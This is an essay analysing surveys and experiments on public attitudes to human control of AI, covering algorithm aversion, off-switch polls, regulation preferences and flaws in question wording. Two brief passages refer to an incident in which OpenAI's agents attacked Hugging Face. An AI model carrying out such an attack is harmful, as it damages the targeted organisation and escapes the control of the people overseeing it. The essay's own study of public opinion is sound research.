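In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer had office workers buy lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket and others were handed one. When she later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had been handed one wanted $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen wanted $8.67. Choosing a ticket doesn't improve the chances of winning, so people can value control even when it doesn't benefit them.

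Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a more useful kind of control. They had found in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked 288 people to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. The researchers randomly varied how much control they had over the model:

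| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Change 10 of the 20 as much as they liked | 73% |
| Change all of them by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

In a second experiment, just under half the participants chose a model they couldn't adjust, but about 70% chose one they could adjust. That share was about the same whether they could adjust the model by up to 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately overall, because more of them used the model.

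Later experiments have mostly confirmed this. Zulia Gubaydullina and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 and again found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output. Letting them influence its input helped much less. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova mostly confirmed the effect in 2023 with people recruited through two online platforms, though they reported some difficulty reproducing the results. They also found that letting people choose the type of algorithm helped, but letting them choose its inputs did not.

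These experiments are good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to rely on a machine. They are weaker evidence about the fear of catastrophe, because participants could lose only a small bonus. If people are almost as satisfied when they can move a prediction by 2 percentiles as when they can move it by 10, a company could be tempted to win the public's trust with a control that does very little.

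### Using AI without letting it decide

Most Americans now use AI, but many are uneasy about it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. That first share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has barely changed since. The 2026 survey was completed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so its results don't reflect that incident.

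Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of these, 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. But fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Somewhat more would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. For each type of decision, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

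Other surveys suggest that people trust AI less when its task requires judgment. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 22.3% of Americans thought that generative AI makes the right decisions without human supervision.

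Starr's distinction may explain the line people draw. People can ignore a chatbot's advice, but a prisoner can't ignore a refusal of parole. Another explanation is that parole matters more than most of what people ask chatbots. The Rutgers figures can't separate the two explanations because all five decisions are both serious and made by someone else. Researchers could separate them by also asking about a trivial decision that AI makes for someone, such as which post office queue to join.

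People want a human involved even when they are told that the machine is better. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a random-dial telephone poll of 1,397 adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March. Interviewers asked them to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a person. 81% preferred using AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone.

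The 81% may have chosen rationally. Human review can make an accurate system's decisions worse, but the question left this out, along with who would make the final decision. A patient may reasonably expect two readers to notice more than one would. The 14% are more revealing because they chose a reader they had been told was less accurate. Some may not have believed this, but others were probably willing to accept more mistakes to deal with a person.

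### What the three stances look like in a poll

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Among respondents, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% disagreed. Support was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%). In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

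The pollsters also asked people to choose between policies, two at a time:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Majorities therefore ranked the policies consistently, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. At most 21% can have preferred the ban to both alternatives, and at most 8% can have preferred no regulation to both. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 44% chose standards in both (78 + 66 − 100).

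The result suggests that qualified optimism is much more popular than techno-utopianism or techno-pessimism. But the policies don't match the stances exactly, so we can't simply count the 8% as techno-utopians, the 21% as techno-pessimists and most of the rest as qualified optimists. Someone might reject regulation because she distrusts the government, even if she expects little from technology. The ban was also temporary, and would have allowed more powerful systems once research had shown that they would be safe. A qualified optimist who thinks control has already fallen behind technology could easily support that. None of the options would have suited a follower of Ellul, who doubted that anyone can steer technology.

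The wording also favoured standards. In the full questions, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the standards option included protection against AI that helps to make biological weapons or evades human control. The option without regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Many people also choose whatever looks like a compromise, though standards still won easily when there was no third option.

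People who expect AI to do good but still want rules are better evidence for qualified optimism. *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, by James and Elbaum, compares surveys from July 2023 and August 2025 by the polling firm Echelon Insights. In 2023, voters expected AI to harm humanity rather than help it, by a margin of 3 points. By 2025, they expected it to help, by 10 points. Support for regulation also rose, and voters came to favour it by 59% to 27%. This suggests that pessimism about AI is not the only reason people want it regulated.

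The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found something similar in two surveys of about 1,300 adults. In the first, conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said this, as did 43% of the small group who expected it to be very positive.

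When the center asked again between 16 June and 19 July, 68% said "too little", a difference that could be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 1,241 people took part in both surveys, so the researchers could compare each person's answers. Answers about AI's likely impact correlated at 0.64 between the surveys, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that first answers didn't help predict second ones. Many people therefore have fairly stable opinions about AI, though the center didn't ask about human control or publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

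### Attitudes outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI, so their attitudes may not be typical. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea.

Many people in the United Kingdom also want a means of stopping AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 people there in late 2024. In that survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is close to the American figure for the off switch, although the British sample came from a panel recruited at random. Unlike the American respondents, the British ones were also told who would hold the power. But neither question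 mentioned a drawback, and few people would call the ability to stop serious harm unimportant.

Both countries are rich democracies. People who fear their government more than AI companies might find its power to stop AI less reassuring, so agreement may not reach 88% everywhere.

### Control over what?

People who want an off switch may be afraid of different things. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Someone who believes this may want an off switch because people misuse machines or because machines break down, and may never have thought about a machine that resists its makers.

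Many people seem more worried about losing their jobs than about machines escaping control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters, when made to choose, lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. The article gives no percentages, so the gap could be small. But the economic worry is widespread, with 79% of respondents in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

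The two worries overlap. The foundation's article points out that, for workers, economic change is tied to the question of who is in charge. A worker whose employer can replace her with a machine has less say over her pay and hours, and if this happens to nearly everyone, people may lose much of their influence over governments too. Business leaders have a different worry. The article reports that 86% think their business should prioritize full ownership and control of the AI systems and data it uses. Managers who want control over their suppliers' software may not intend to share it with their staff.

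Many people are also unhappy about who controls AI now. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they didn't and 46% didn't know enough to say. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Improving the off switch in a company's data centre would do little for people who object to the company deciding when to use it.

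Wanting control also doesn't mean that people will vote for it. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 1% of 1,012 likely voters named AI as the country's biggest issue, compared with 29% for the cost of living. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of the whole sample, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of the whole sample, didn't put AI in their top two.

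It may be too harsh to say that voters don't care. A voter might be frightened of AI but think that politicians can do more about her rent. She might expect extinction to be centuries away. Or she might have said "likely" without much thought, since survey respondents aren't asked to act on their answers. In each case, politicians would have little to lose by ignoring the demand for control, at least for now.

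### A considered view or a reaction to wording?

The AI Policy Institute's 86% comes from a question that makes agreeing easy. People answering agree-or-disagree questions tend to agree. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Both groups were random samples of the same public, so the two figures should add up to no more than 100%. The extra 17 points suggest that roughly one person in six would agree with whichever statement they were given.

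If just as many people agreed with the off-switch question out of habit, 69% of the sample would still have agreed for some other reason. That is 83% of the remaining respondents (69 / 83), so the habit of agreeing explains very little of the result.

More importantly, the pollsters didn't tell respondents that shutting down a powerful system might also interrupt hospitals or payments, or that the alarm might be false. They didn't specify what the switch would be or who would control it, and nobody can yet promise that one would work on a very capable system. By using the word "guaranteed", they therefore offered respondents a benefit without mentioning any drawbacks. They had also primed respondents to favour an off switch. In the published list of questions, the off switch comes after several questions about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and after a statement that "there is a serious risk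 of losing control of these systems". The institute says it used neutral ordering and avoided items meant to push people towards an answer, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

The institute also has a policy interest, since it both promotes AI regulation and measures support for it. Campaigners already know that the off switch is a popular demand. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, recommends describing AI's present harms, then the attack on Hugging Face, then the possibility of catastrophe, and finally proposing that companies must have a "kill switch". A poll that describes the danger before offering the remedy may partly be measuring how persuasive that sequence is.

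Its respondents also came from online panels that anyone can join. People sometimes click through such surveys carelessly or give false answers to get the reward. When Pew tested one such survey in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and says that its results closely matched YouGov's when YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023. But YouGov also recruits volunteers, so both could have the same bias.

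The results by age are one sign of such a problem. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 or over. Annenberg, which uses a randomly recruited panel, found the opposite pattern in June and July, when 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or over. The questions differed, so both results could be right, but it would be unwise to rely on either poll for what young people think.

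Support for control does survive questions that give people a reason to say no. Echelon Insights (2026) surveyed 1,002 likely voters between 19 and 23 February and offered them a choice between two statements, one for regulation and one against. The following table compares the bare off-switch question with questions that mention a drawback:

| Question | Drawback mentioned | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
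| Off switch (AI Policy Institute) | None | 86% | 6% |
| Formal safety review of advanced models (AI Policy Institute) | Red tape, slower innovation and too much power for officials | 65% | 19% |
| Regulation in general (Echelon Insights) | Could do more harm than good to a new industry | 65% | 22% |
| Strict regulation (Rutgers) | Minimal regulation would promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Government safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | Slower American AI and too much government influence | 59% | 23% |
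| Safety standards shared with other countries (AI Policy Institute) | Adversaries such as China carry on without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

These are different proposals, so wording alone doesn't explain the fall from 86% to between 55% and 65%. But every proposal still had clearly more support than opposition. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, also found that voters consistently chose rules even when this might mean America losing its lead in AI. A cautious conclusion is that somewhat more than half of American voters want firmer control of AI even after hearing an objection, and that many others stop wanting it once they hear one.

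Views on particular uses of AI seem less settled. Quinnipiac's respondents opposed, by 51% to 36%, letting the military use AI to select targets. Two months later, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told people that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it, and more people supported this than opposed it. One explanation is that the second question mentioned a benefit and no civilian deaths. People may also have applied the same principle to what they took to be two different cases, since "select" suggests that AI decides whom to attack, while "identify" leaves room for a person to decide.

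### Questions that would tell the difference

People with considered opinions may still change their answers when a poll question changes. Someone who has thought about off switches should be less keen on one that would shut down a hospital, but her answer shouldn't depend on whether the pollster asks if there "should be" an off switch or if there is "no need" for one. To distinguish a considered view from a reaction to wording, pollsters should therefore vary both details that ought to matter and details that ought not to.

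Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 people at random and divide them, also at random, into four groups:

1. The first answers the AI Policy Institute's question as it stands.
2. The second hears the reverse, that powerful AI systems don't need a guaranteed off switch.
3. The third learns that using the switch would interrupt hospital bookings and card payments for a day, and that some alarms would be false.
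4. The fourth learns who would hold the switch, which might be the company, the president or a court.

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4 points between any two of the first three groups is unlikely to be chance. If the first two groups gave matching answers and support fell moderately in the third, people would seem to have a real view that takes drawbacks into account. If reversing the question changed the result by 30 points, the 86% would be very weak evidence of public opinion. The fourth group would show whether people want an off switch regardless of who controls it or only if the right people control it, though comparing the three holders reliably would take a larger group.

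Surveys on AI policy could usefully include a question about a proposal that doesn't exist. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion on it. If a similar share of respondents today had firm views on an invented AI law, researchers would know to discount some of the answers about real ones.

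A series of choices can show how much people would give up for human control, which even the best yes-or-no question can't do. For example, patients could choose between a system that reads scans alone and a slightly less accurate one in which a doctor has the final say. Researchers would vary the difference in accuracy until half the patients switched to the machine. If that happened at 3 percentage points, the typical patient would accept up to 30 more wrong readings in every 1,000 so that a doctor could decide. Quinnipiac's question can't produce such a figure because it left out what people would lose by involving a human.
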